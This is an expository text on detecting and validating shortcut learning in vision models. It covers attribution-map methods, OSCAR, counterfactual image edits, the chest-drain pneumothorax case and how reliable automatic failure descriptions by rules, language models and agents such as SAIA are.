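A bright spot on a single attribution map may be noise from the network or from the method that produced the map. If the spot falls on the same copyright mark in many images, noise is an unlikely explanation. Evaluators can also check whether the spot persists when the network changes slightly.

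Bykov, Höhne and colleagues measured this for single pictures in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed value for each. An evaluator can draw many slightly different networks from this distribution and compute a map from each. The evaluator can also get such variants from an ordinary network, for example by randomly switching off some of its units.

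The method then takes percentiles at each pixel. Suppose 100 networks give a pixel on the copyright mark a relevance between 0.6 and 0.8. The pixel will be bright in the 5th-percentile map, which shows the relevance that about 95 of the networks exceed. A pixel in the grass that gets 0.9 from ten networks and zero from the rest will be dark in that map but bright in the 95th-percentile map. On two horse pictures from PASCAL VOC, the copyright mark was highly relevant even in the 5th-percentile map, so the networks relied on it consistently.

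Bykov and colleagues also tested the maps on handwritten digits placed over random photographs, where only the digit should matter. With 100 separately trained networks, more than 99.9% of the positive relevance in the 5th-percentile map lay on the digit, compared with 94% for an average map. But with one method of approximating a Bayesian network, the share was lower for the 5th-percentile map (78%) than for the average map (85%).

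Agreement between networks is also limited as evidence. Variants of one trained network share whatever that network learned by accident, and a flaw in the attribution method can affect every map in the same way. A pattern that recurs across images and across separately trained networks is a much better candidate for a shortcut, but it still needs to be confirmed.

### OSCAR: comparing three models

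SpRAy needs no prior suspicion, but a person has to judge the groups. If an evaluator already suspects an attribute, such as a patient's sex, a statistical test is possible. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, presented one called OSCAR, which compares three networks:

- The *audited model* performs the task and may use a shortcut.
- The *attribute model* predicts the suspected attribute.
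- The *balanced model* performs the same task as the audited model, but its training data has little or no correlation between the attribute and the label.

For every test image, OSCAR computes an attribution map from each model, divides it into regions and ranks them by average relevance. Each region's median rank across all images then gives one ranking per model. OSCAR fits straight lines to predict the audited and attribute models' rankings from the balanced model's, and correlates the prediction errors. This partial correlation is high if the audited and attribute models' rankings have similarities that the balanced model's ranking does not explain.

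In this invented example, the task is to recognise blond hair and the suspected attribute is gender. Rank 1 is the most important region.

| Region | Balanced model | Attribute model | Audited model | Share of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2% |
| Forehead | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0% |
| Eyes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11% |
| Chin | 4 | 1 | 1 | 47% |
| Background | 5 | 5 | 5 | 40% |

The partial correlation is 0.90. The chin contributes most because both the audited model and the attribute model rank it far higher than the line predicts. All three models rank the background last, but it contributes almost as much as the chin because the same two models rank it lower than predicted. A region that stands out on OSCAR's map of contributions may therefore be one that the models rely on least.

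To test the method, Achara and colleagues planted strong correlations in three datasets. They linked sex with hair colour in celebrity portraits from CelebA, with fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from CheXpert, and with Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The 10,000 training portraits included 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. With a ResNet-50, the partial correlation was about 0.96 for the portraits, 0.91 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. When the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the portraits.

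OSCAR computes its p-values by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often a correlation at least as strong appears by chance. These p-values are probably too low, because shuffling treats neighbouring regions as unrelated when they have similar ranks. The ranks are similar because the ResNet-50 maps for the portraits and X-rays come from a layer that divides the picture into only 7 × 7 cells, and the software stretches them over a finer grid. The correlation fell as the planted link weakened, which is better evidence that the method measures something real.

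The same experiments show that a network can represent gender without using it to judge hair colour, so finding an attribute in a model's embedding is not enough to confirm a shortcut. A simple classifier could predict gender from the biased network's embedding with an AUC of 0.982, where AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The AUC was almost as high for the balanced network, at 0.972, although that network was much more accurate on the rare combinations.

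Achara and colleagues also weakened the trained networks' features in regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut and strengthened those in regions linked to the task. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of label and attribute.

| Data and network | Original | OSCAR's regions | Randomly moved regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Portraits, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
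| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

For the portraits, especially with ResNet-50, this is good evidence that OSCAR located regions that mattered. The evidence is weak for the X-rays, possibly because the signs of a patient's sex are spread over much of the image and overlap with the lungs.

### Several cues in one dataset

OSCAR produces one ranking for the whole test set, which can hide a cue that matters only in some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, a 2026 follow-up from the same laboratory, makes the comparison separately for each image. A shortcut map shows where the audited model agrees with the attribute model, and a task map shows where the audited model agrees with the balanced model. An algorithm then describes each pair of maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, called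 shortcut groups. An image can belong to several groups at once.

The researchers tested this on five datasets, three of them medical, again with planted correlations. In the portraits, of the ten images that best fitted one group, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, and the network got nine of the ten wrong. In the chest X-rays, the shortcut maps highlighted the shadow of the breasts and areas below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs.

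The groups are useful for finding errors. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The fifth ranked riskiest contained between 32% and 74% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network. A simpler ranking, based only on how little an image's attribution map agreed with the balanced model's, did better in nine of ten cases. Agreement with the attribute model predicted errors poorly, and in three cases no better than choosing images at random. The errors were thus more closely linked to missing task evidence than to visible reliance on the suspected attribute.

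To test whether the shortcut maps mark the cue, the researchers covered the highlighted regions and ran the networks again. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of label and attribute. If the covered regions contained the cue, the gap should shrink. These are the results for a vision transformer, in percentage points, with an eighth of each image covered:

| Dataset | Suspected cue | Nothing covered | Shortcut regions | Task regions | Random regions |
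|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 23.7 | 28.1 | 74.4 | 32.5 |
| CheXpert (fluid around the lungs) | Sex | 36.9 | 29.6 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | Background | 41.6 | 42.5 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | Hospital | 31.6 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 35.9 |
| ISIC2019 (melanoma) | Image collection | 38.2 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 36.7 |

Covering the shortcut regions clearly helped only for the chest X-rays. For melanoma, covering the task regions helped just as much. Part of the reason is that covering an eighth of the image leaves much of a landscape visible. Hospitals also differ in how they stain and scan tissue, which affects the whole image, so the cue is not confined to a small region. The task maps worked better, since covering the regions they marked usually reduced accuracy more than covering random ones.

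The list of risky images also changes somewhat with each training run. Only about 26 to 53% of the selected images were the same between pairs of separately trained networks. Both methods need a named attribute, labels for it and a second, balanced training set, so an auditor can use them to test a suspicion about sex or hospital but would not have discovered the copyright mark with them.

### Removing, inserting and swapping the cue

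The most direct way to confirm a shortcut is a counterfactual test, which changes one property of an image, keeps the rest fixed and checks whether the model's output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the copyright mark from a picture of a horse, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier classified it as a horse.

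Removing the mark tests whether the model needed it for that picture, and inserting it tests whether the mark can produce the answer without a horse. A model that combines several cues may keep its answer when the mark is removed, because the hurdles remain, but also give that answer when the mark is inserted into a picture of something else. An evaluator should make both edits on many pictures and report how often the answer changes.

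Any edit can also leave traces, such as a blurred patch or a sharp edge, and the model may react to those instead of the intended change. In the study of shortcut groups, a ResNet was used to detect tumours in tissue images in which the researchers had covered many tiny squares. Its accuracy fell by 24 points when the squares were placed at random, but by only 6 when they hid regions important to the task. The scattered squares evidently disrupted the network more than the loss of relevant information did.

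A good control is an equally large edit elsewhere in the picture. A second model is also useful. When the researchers removed the copyright mark from a horse picture, the deep network's output hardly changed, so the edit had not made the horse unrecognisable.

To change the background, the evaluator has to cut out the object and place it in front of another scene. The Waterbirds dataset consists of such composites. In the version used for the shortcut groups, 98% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared in front of water and 98% of the landbirds in front of land. The test set contained equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. The gap between the best and worst combination was 42 points for the vision transformer, but 6 for one trained on balanced backgrounds. For a ResNet, the gaps were 24 and 3 points.

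The balanced networks classified the same composites, with the same cut edges and difficult birds, and did almost equally well on every combination, so the large gap must come mainly from the link between bird and background in the training data. An evaluator who cannot retrain the model can put each bird in front of several land and water scenes. If the model's prediction changes between land and water but not between two lakes, the cause is probably the type of background rather than the editing.

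Unusual photographs can test for shortcuts without any editing. When Lapuschkin and colleagues used a picture of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane", while the deep network still detected evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline. Such a photograph has no editing traces, but it differs from an ordinary boat picture in more than the missing water, because the wreck is also rusty, broken and tilted.

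### Comparing matched images

Sometimes an evaluator cannot convincingly edit the suspected property. Removing an umbrella from a photograph, for instance, means inventing the person behind it. The evaluator can instead compare existing images that differ in that property but are otherwise similar.

In this invented example, a detector appears to be bad at finding people under umbrellas:

| Pedestrians | Legs hidden | Legs visible | All |
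|---|---|---|---|
| Under an umbrella | 28 of 80 missed (35%) | 1 of 20 missed (5%) | 29% |
| Without an umbrella | 35 of 100 missed (35%) | 45 of 900 missed (5%) | 8% |

The overall miss rate is 21 percentage points higher for people under umbrellas than for people without them. But the gap disappears if the evaluator compares each person under an umbrella only with people whose legs are equally visible. The umbrella itself had no effect, and the miss rate was higher because people under umbrellas more often have their legs hidden.

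With many properties, exact matches become rare. The method of Gannamaneni and colleagues from 2023, which separated the two weak pedestrian figures described earlier, looks for the closest match instead. They used 24,424 computer-generated pedestrians, for whom the simulator had recorded properties such as distance from the car, visible share of the body and position in the picture. To find out whether a figure is hard to recognise, the method takes these steps:

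1. Scale every numerical property to run from 0 to 1, so that metres and pixels count equally.
2. Take each pedestrian in the smaller of the two groups and find the one in the other group with the most similar properties. Leave out the property under test, in this case the figure itself.
3. Discard pairs whose distance exceeds a limit, which was usually 0.2.
4. Average the difference in performance over the remaining pairs.

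The evaluator then compares this matched difference with the difference between the two group averages. If the matched difference is much smaller, the named property is probably not the cause. The pedestrians without a close match are worth inspecting, because they may share the property that is the cause.

A strict limit on distance leaves few pairs, and these may not be typical of the slice, while a loose one allows pairs of pedestrians who differ in other ways. Several pedestrians can also share the same match, so the number of pairs can overstate the amount of evidence.

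The method also controls only for recorded properties. A simulator records them automatically, but a collection of street photographs rarely lists the distance and visibility of every pedestrian. Even with a perfect match on all recorded properties, something unrecorded, such as the contrast between a coat and the wall behind it, could explain the difference. A difference that remains after matching also doesn't prove a shortcut, since a figure may be hard to recognise simply because figures like it were rare in training.

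### Pneumothorax and chest drains

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but it is a sign that somebody has already diagnosed the patient.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that had learned from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then recorded for every pneumothorax in the test set whether a drain was visible, which 80% of them had. The network's performance depended heavily on it:

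| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The three figures probably come from slightly different sets of images, because the overall AUC should be about 0.91 if both kinds of case were compared with the same healthy patients. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is still large, and it matters because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a patient with a drain is already receiving care. A hospital that chose the network for its overall score would get a tool that is worse at detecting pneumothorax in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

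The researchers call this kind of weakness hidden stratification, where a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. They also checked whether an algorithm could have found it, by clustering the pneumothorax cases by the network's embedding. Only 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same procedure barely separated the known subgroups in the X-rays of limbs.

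But poor performance without drains does not prove that the network uses them, because cases without a drain might be smaller or harder to see. The labels are also a problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images in the collection are labeled positive even though they were taken after treatment. If the air has already gone, the drain may be the only visible reason for the label.

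Patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax provide a better test. If the drain is a cue, the network should be more likely to report a pneumothorax in them as well. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the confidence of pneumothorax classifiers was consistently higher when a drain was present, in both men and women, and in patients with and without the condition. The size or visibility of the pneumothorax cannot explain the difference in patients who don't have one. But those with a drain may differ in other ways, such as being sicker or having more tubes and wires, so the drain could be one of several cues.

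*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a more controlled set-up. In the training data, 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain. The test set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, so a model can't gain from the correlation there. CheXpert has no drain labels, so the researchers trained a classifier to supply them and kept only its most confident predictions. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.84 on just 60 test images. Keeping only confident predictions reduces wrong labels but probably favours X-rays on which the drain is easy to see.

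Recent medical models still need this kind of audit. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that a model can have good average accuracy and still fail badly on individual findings. The researchers gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so that the model would not look biased just because one group had more hard-to-detect conditions. They repeated the main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, so that the result would not depend on labels taken from written reports.

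A radiologist can see a drain in an X-ray, but some cues are invisible to the eye. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that performance can also depend on properties of the image signal that hospitals do not record. Searching the patient data cannot reveal these cues. Clustering the embeddings may miss them too, because training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation.

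### When context is legitimate evidence

Counterfactual tests can show that a model uses the background, but not that it is wrong to do so. People also recognise a distant boat partly by the water around it. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the use of context by dividing the average relevance outside an object's box by the average inside it, so a higher ratio means more use of context. The Fisher vector classifier had high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, which it recognised partly by water and sky. The deep network mostly relied on the objects themselves, but used more context for chairs, tables and sofas, which often appear together.

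A high ratio is therefore a reason to test the model, but it is not evidence of a fault. If the model will only analyse pictures from harbour cameras, for example, learning to ignore the water could make it less accurate without any benefit.

Whether a model should use chest drains as a clue depends on what the hospital uses the model for. Someone searching an archive for patients who have had a pneumothorax could reasonably rely on them. A system that decides which new X-rays a doctor should see first must work without them, because the urgent patients do not have drains yet. For that system, the relevant AUC is 0.77, and the developers should test any improvement on patients without drains.

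## How far automatic descriptions of failures can be trusted

Before developers can act on a group of failures, someone has to describe what the images share. Reviewing hundreds of groups takes people a long time, so software increasingly writes the descriptions. The software has to name something the failing images have in common, and that shared feature has to be the reason the model fails on them.

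### Three ways a description can be wrong

In an invented example, a detector misses 20 pedestrians with similar embeddings, and a program describes the group as "pedestrians under umbrellas".

The description may not fit the images. If only six of the 20 people carry an umbrella, and the program mistook hoods and awnings for umbrellas in the other images, anyone who looks through the group will notice the error.

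The description may fit, but the detector may do well on other such images. Suppose 17 of the 20 people carry umbrellas, but the test set contains 400 people under umbrellas and the detector finds 92% of them, the same share as for everyone else. To notice this, an evaluator has to look at the successes too. Liu and colleagues therefore call a property an error attribute only if

error rate on images of a class with the property ≫ error rate on images of the same class without it

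Even if the description fits and the detector does miss more people under umbrellas, the cause may be that their legs are more often hidden. To find out, an evaluator needs matched images or a counterfactual test.

Checking the fit is cheap, while collecting new images and testing causes cost much more. Evaluations of describing software often check only the fit.

### Sorting ImageNet errors by rule

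The simplest kind of automatic description assigns each error to a fixed category. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote rules that sort mistakes into the four categories of the expert panel that reviewed ViT-3B, and ran them on 962 models. The rules work in this order:

1. Discard errors where the prediction is an overlapping class or a second valid label.
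2. Call the error fine-grained if the prediction and the label belong to the same group of similar classes. The researchers defined 161 such groups by hand.
3. Otherwise, find the ten training images with the most similar CLIP embeddings. If one of them has a label from the same group as the prediction, the picture probably shows something that resembles the predicted class. CLIP then picks the best name for it from a longer list. If that name is not an ImageNet class, the error is fine-grained but out of vocabulary.
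4. Call the error non-prototypical if the panel had listed the picture as an unusual example of its class.
5. Call it a spurious correlation if the predicted class and a correct label often appear together in other pictures.
6. Count whatever remains as an unexplained failure.

Each error goes into the first category that fits, so it gets the mildest explanation that applies. The table compares the categories the rules chose (rows) with those the panel chose (columns) for ViT-3B's 378 mistakes.

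| Rules' category | Fine-grained | Out of vocabulary | Non-prototypical | Spurious correlation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 192 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 224 |
| Out of vocabulary | 15 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 49 |
| Non-prototypical | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 10 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 31 |
| Unexplained | 25 | 14 | 0 | 23 | 62 |
| All | 242 | 54 | 30 | 52 | 378 |

The rules explained 316 of the mistakes and chose the panel's category for 231 of them, or 73.1%. But the panel had called 217 of the 316 fine-grained, so a program that always answered "fine-grained" would have agreed with it 69% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for such lopsided categories:

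kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Given how often the panel and the rules used each category, we would expect them to agree on 52% of the mistakes by chance. Kappa is then (0.731 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the rules copied the non-prototypical category from the panel's list.

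The rules did worst on spurious correlations, the category closest to shortcuts. The panel attributed 52 errors to spurious correlations. The rules flagged 31, and only 7 of those were among the panel's 52. An evaluator looking for the panel's cases would have done better among the 62 failures the rules left unexplained, which included 23 of them.

Part of the reason is the order of the rules, since earlier rules had already put 22 of the 52 cases into one of the two fine-grained categories. The other 23 missed cases reached the co-occurrence rule, but it did not catch them. Peychev and colleagues built this rule from 6,622 images that had more than one label, which gave 1,019 pairs of classes that appeared together at least twice. The rule can therefore catch a case only if both the cue and the predicted object are ImageNet classes. If a green pasture leads a model to predict "ox", no pair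 can match, because ImageNet has no class for pasture. The pairs also come from the validation images, whereas a model learns its shortcuts from the training images, where other things may appear together.

The rule can also flag the wrong errors, because it uses only the labels and does not test whether the model used the cue. In an example from the paper, a model predicts "ski" for a picture that shows a ski mask and a mountain but no skis. The mountain may have caused the error, but the model may also have misidentified the shape of something in the picture.

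Peychev and colleagues reply that the panel's judgement is also subjective. They reviewed the 85 explained errors on which the rules and the panel disagreed, and found the panel's category clearly better in only 32. If the other 53 counted as agreement, the rate would rise to 90%. But the researchers were judging their own rules, and they counted every tie in the rules' favour by asking only whether the panel's category was clearly better. Neither they nor the panel tested what caused the errors, so the comparison measures how closely the rules match expert opinion.

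Across the 962 models, the share of unexplained failures fell as accuracy rose, and the rules classified up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects as spurious correlations. The 15% figure is a poor estimate of how often shortcuts cause errors, because the rule behind it performed poorly on ViT-3B. The rules are more useful for comparing models, because the same criteria apply to every model, whereas a panel's standards may change over time.

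### What people conclude from a slice

Most slice discovery methods leave a person to describe the slices. In 2023, the user study in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested how well this worked. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs and chose five of those objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the network's errors, which made 60 groups of images.

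Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of images without knowing how an algorithm had chosen the groups. For each group, they looked at 20 images with the errors marked in red, described where the model does worse and ticked the images that matched their description. Three students described each group, which gave 180 hypotheses in total.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description, then picked out up to 40 real matches by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136 to test.

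| Source of the images | Images that matched the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Domino's slices were clearly better than random errors, but PlaneSpot's advantage could be due to chance. People found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted about the same number of images. But half of the hypotheses from PlaneSpot were wrong.

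Coherence did not predict correctness. The correlation between the number of matching images and the size of the accuracy gap was only 0.08. Among hypotheses with at least 15 of 20 images matching, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. The likely reason is the selection effect described earlier, in which a method picks the failures out of a group on which the model mostly succeeds.

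People also drew different conclusions from the same images. All three readers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two methods, and all three disagreed for 30%. One slice they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza. Most sets of 20 photographs share several properties, and the photographs alone don't show which one matters. A language model given the same 20 photographs has the same problem.

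Several participants asked to see more of the model's results, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check a description. The researchers suggest that tools should show images that fit the description but on which the model does well, as counter-evidence. Existing tools tend to retrieve the images most similar to the examples that prompted the hypothesis, which can strengthen a false belief.

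### Summaries written by language models

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector's failures automatically. It clusters false alarms and misses by the embeddings of each object and its surroundings. LLaVA, a vision-language model, then answers fixed questions about each failure, such as what the weather is like and whether anything blocks the view. GPT-3.5, which receives only the answers, generates up to ten more questions and writes down the most likely reason. A filter removes the reasons least like the rest of the cluster, and GPT-3.5 summarizes the others in a few sentences.

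Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance judged the summaries for detectors of dogs, cars, chairs and people. They agreed with 65% of the summaries, were neutral about 21% and disagreed with 14%. These figures measure how plausible the summaries looked beside a sample of failures. The experts had not tested whether the detectors did well on other images that fitted a summary, or whether the cause it gave was right.

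According to the summary of one cluster of dog pictures, the detector mistook towels, pillows or furniture for part of the dog. More likely, the detector had found only part of each dog, or the towels had hidden the rest. Most of the explanations for single pictures were sound. They mentioned that the box covered only part of the dog and that towels and pillows lay nearby. GPT-3.5 apparently combined these two facts into a cause that no picture supported.

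Another of GPT-3.5's explanations was that the detector had mistaken a sleeping baby girl for a person. Since a baby is a person, the detector's box was probably badly placed, or the annotators had missed her. The prompt described the detection as a false alarm, and GPT-3.5 supplied a reason. The experts noticed similar cases. In a cluster of airport scenes, the summary mentioned trucks and aeroplanes that the detector had mistaken for cars, but one expert saw real cars that nobody had labelled.

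VISLIX also lets users test their own hypotheses, but the test is weak. One expert suspected that snow was a problem and searched for cars in snow. The search returned 5 false alarms and 8 misses, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which imply only three correct detections. The program searches the explanations, which exist only for failures, and then adds successes with nearby embeddings. Snowy pictures in which the detector found every car may therefore be missing from the count, so the result does not show that snow lowers the detector's accuracy.

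A description can still be useful when its explanation is unproven. Yan and colleagues picked eight weak slices of the person detector and retrieved training images that matched the slices' descriptions. After one more round of training on these images, the detector's average precision rose from 75.4% to 78.5%, while a round on the ordinary training data lowered it to 72.7%. Retrieving images by visual similarity worked just as well, at 78.8%. The descriptions were good enough to find relevant images, but the experiment does not show that they gave the correct cause of the failures.

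Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5, but some recent evaluations give a stronger model less evidence. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark on images from the life sciences, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign a cause to each failure without seeing the image. Claude must treat the reference answer as true, choose exactly one cause, and avoid generic causes such as a failure of perception. A chart of these causes therefore cannot show that a reference answer was wrong, and will probably understate how often the tested models misread an image.

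### Describing the model's own units

Another approach describes the tested model's features instead of its failed pictures. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) present a method that names each unit of a network. It collects the pictures that activate the unit most strongly and crops them to the relevant part. For ImageNet, 30 pictures per unit were enough. It then averages the CLIP embeddings of the crops and names the unit with whichever phrase on a prepared list has the embedding most similar to this average. A unit that resembles none of the phrases stays unnamed.

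To audit a model, the user writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious ones. For a classifier of skin lesions, the valid list could contain the signs of melanoma that doctors look for, such as an irregular border, and the spurious list could contain a ruler lying beside the mole. A unit that resembles "ruler" is suspicious. A unit that resembles nothing on either list is unexpected, so a person should look at it. Relevance scores measure how much each unit contributed to a given decision.

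The units come from the tested model, so the method can point to a feature the model uses rather than one its failures merely share. It can also draw attention to units nobody had thought to name. But the names depend on CLIP. If CLIP cannot distinguish two patterns, their units will get the same name. A unit that responds to both rulers and hair has an average embedding between the two, which may resemble neither. Even a correctly named unit is only a candidate cause until somebody changes the picture or the unit and checks whether the error rate changes.

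### Agents that run their own experiments

A multimodal agent is a program in which a language model plans the work, uses tools such as an image generator, and decides on the next step from the results. An agent can therefore test a description as well as write one. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one called SAIA, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user gives it a vision model and an object, such as "vase", and SAIA looks for properties that raise or lower the model's score for that object:

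1. Retrieve the real photographs with the highest scores and suggest what they share, for example flowers in the vase.
2. Generate new pictures, or edit existing ones, to change one property at a time, and run the vision model on them.
3. Revise the hypotheses until one of them explains the scores.
4. Have a separate language model write ten prompts for pictures that should get a high score if the hypothesis is right, and ten for pictures that should get a low one.
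5. Generate these pictures and compare the scores. If the two groups are not far enough apart, start again with the new evidence.

SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds and never runs more than ten. Ten rounds cost about three dollars. Its edits are counterfactual tests, so it can gather evidence about causes that a summary of failed pictures can't provide.

To measure SAIA's accuracy, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial models with known biases. Each one combines an object detector with a second network that checks for a chosen property and lowers the score if the property is missing. For example, one model detects birds but gives them a lower score if they aren't on a beach. GPT-4 then picked which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. When the bias was strong, it picked SAIA's description over that of each of three simpler methods in 59 to 62% of comparisons, where 50%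 would mean no difference.

Ten further models each responded to two properties. When a model gave a high score only if both properties were present, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either property was enough, it found both in only one of five. An older agent called MAIA, which does not check its own conclusions, never found both. These samples are tiny, but the difference makes sense, because when either property is enough, changing one at a time makes both look irrelevant. For example, one bench detector responds to wooden benches or to beaches. If the agent turns a wooden bench on a beach into a metal one, the score stays high because of the beach, and if it moves the wooden bench to a city, the score stays high because of the wood. SAIA concluded that this detector gave higher scores to traditional park benches in natural settings.

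SAIA was also worse at finding biases that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector's bias towards men. Li and colleagues think that Claude's expectations limit which hypotheses it considers. The image generator was biased too. It almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie, so SAIA could hardly tell whether a detector was responding to ties or to men. When Li and colleagues deliberately biased the generator's prompts towards men, SAIA still found the tie detector's bias towards men but needed more rounds. SAIA coped fairly well with broken tools. In one test, half of the generator's prompts were empty, so the pictures were unrelated to the request, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the trials.

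The agent then examined two widely used models, CLIP and the detector YOLOv8. Li and colleagues checked the agent's findings on real photographs with and without the suspected cue. The table gives the average scores for each group.

| Model and object | Suspected cue | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
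| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at an angle | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The effect has the same direction in every row, which supports the descriptions, but its size changes in real photographs. The gap for teachers shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02, while the gap for pedestrians doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. The cause of the pedestrian result is uncertain because the comparison did not match the photographs for distance or visibility. People on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera and less often hidden than people elsewhere in the street.

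A lower score is also not necessarily a failure, since YOLOv8 may still detect a pedestrian whose score has dropped from 0.54 to 0.33, depending on the threshold the developer sets. Using context can be reasonable too. A classroom is reasonable evidence that somebody is a teacher, because a person's appearance rarely shows their job. To find out whether the crosswalk is a shortcut, an evaluator would have to edit it out of real street scenes and count the additional misses.

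### Vocabulary and relations

A program can name the cause of a failure only if its vocabulary includes a term for that cause. In *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to find weaknesses without labelled pictures. They trained a small network to translate CLIP's embeddings into those of the tested model, so that they could use phrases such as "a photo of a landbird in water" instead of photographs. A language model supplied the properties to test.

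For blond hair in the CelebA portraits, the method correctly returned "man" and "beard", but also "blue" and "grin". For the Waterbirds composites, some words made no sense and a person had to remove them. Jiang and colleagues used the words to retrieve pictures and counted how many of the top ten belonged to the known weak group. The share was 95% for Waterbirds and 100% for CelebA, but only 56% for NICO++, a dataset of animals, plants and vehicles in six kinds of surroundings. Three other methods scored at least 70% on Waterbirds and CelebA, but between 19% and 62% on NICO++. Good results on a well-known shortcut such as the Waterbirds background are therefore a poor predictor of results on more varied pictures.

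Relations between objects are harder to capture than things a single word can name. Whole sentences help, as GH-ESD showed with phrases such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", but the program must also apply the sentence to the right object. For the hypothesis "faces partially hidden by objects", eight of the ten best matches were right when Zhang and colleagues' program evaluated each face separately, compared with six when it evaluated the whole image.

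Current models still misread some relations. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 multimodal models on visual reasoning in pictures and videos. In 15% of the failures on pictures, a model assumed that two things that overlap in the flat picture were lined up in space. Letting the models work step by step as agents reduced other common causes of failure by 19 to 37%, but this one only fell from 102 cases to 101. A program with this weakness could easily misjudge whether a car hides a pedestrian or only stands beside one.

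### Missing evidence and shared errors

Language models tend to give an answer even when the evidence for it is missing. *Fine-MFA* (2026) measured this on a related task, in which one agent has to find where another went wrong. With all the images, the investigating agent scored 40.6 for tracing the error to its source. It scored 35.6 without any images, but only 31.3 when the researchers hid just the images relevant to the failure, apparently because the remaining images misled it. A program that describes an image model's failure on a street scene may be misled in the same way if it sees only a crop without the obstacle.

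Stronger models do not remove the problem if the describing model and the tested model make the same mistakes. In the experiment with missing bicycle handlebars and kettle spouts described earlier, nine models released in 2026 were all wrong on 73 pictures. If one of them had to explain another's failure on such a picture of a bicycle, it would probably also describe the bicycle as complete and attribute the failure to something else. Its description would then be accurate except about the missing handlebars, which caused the failure.

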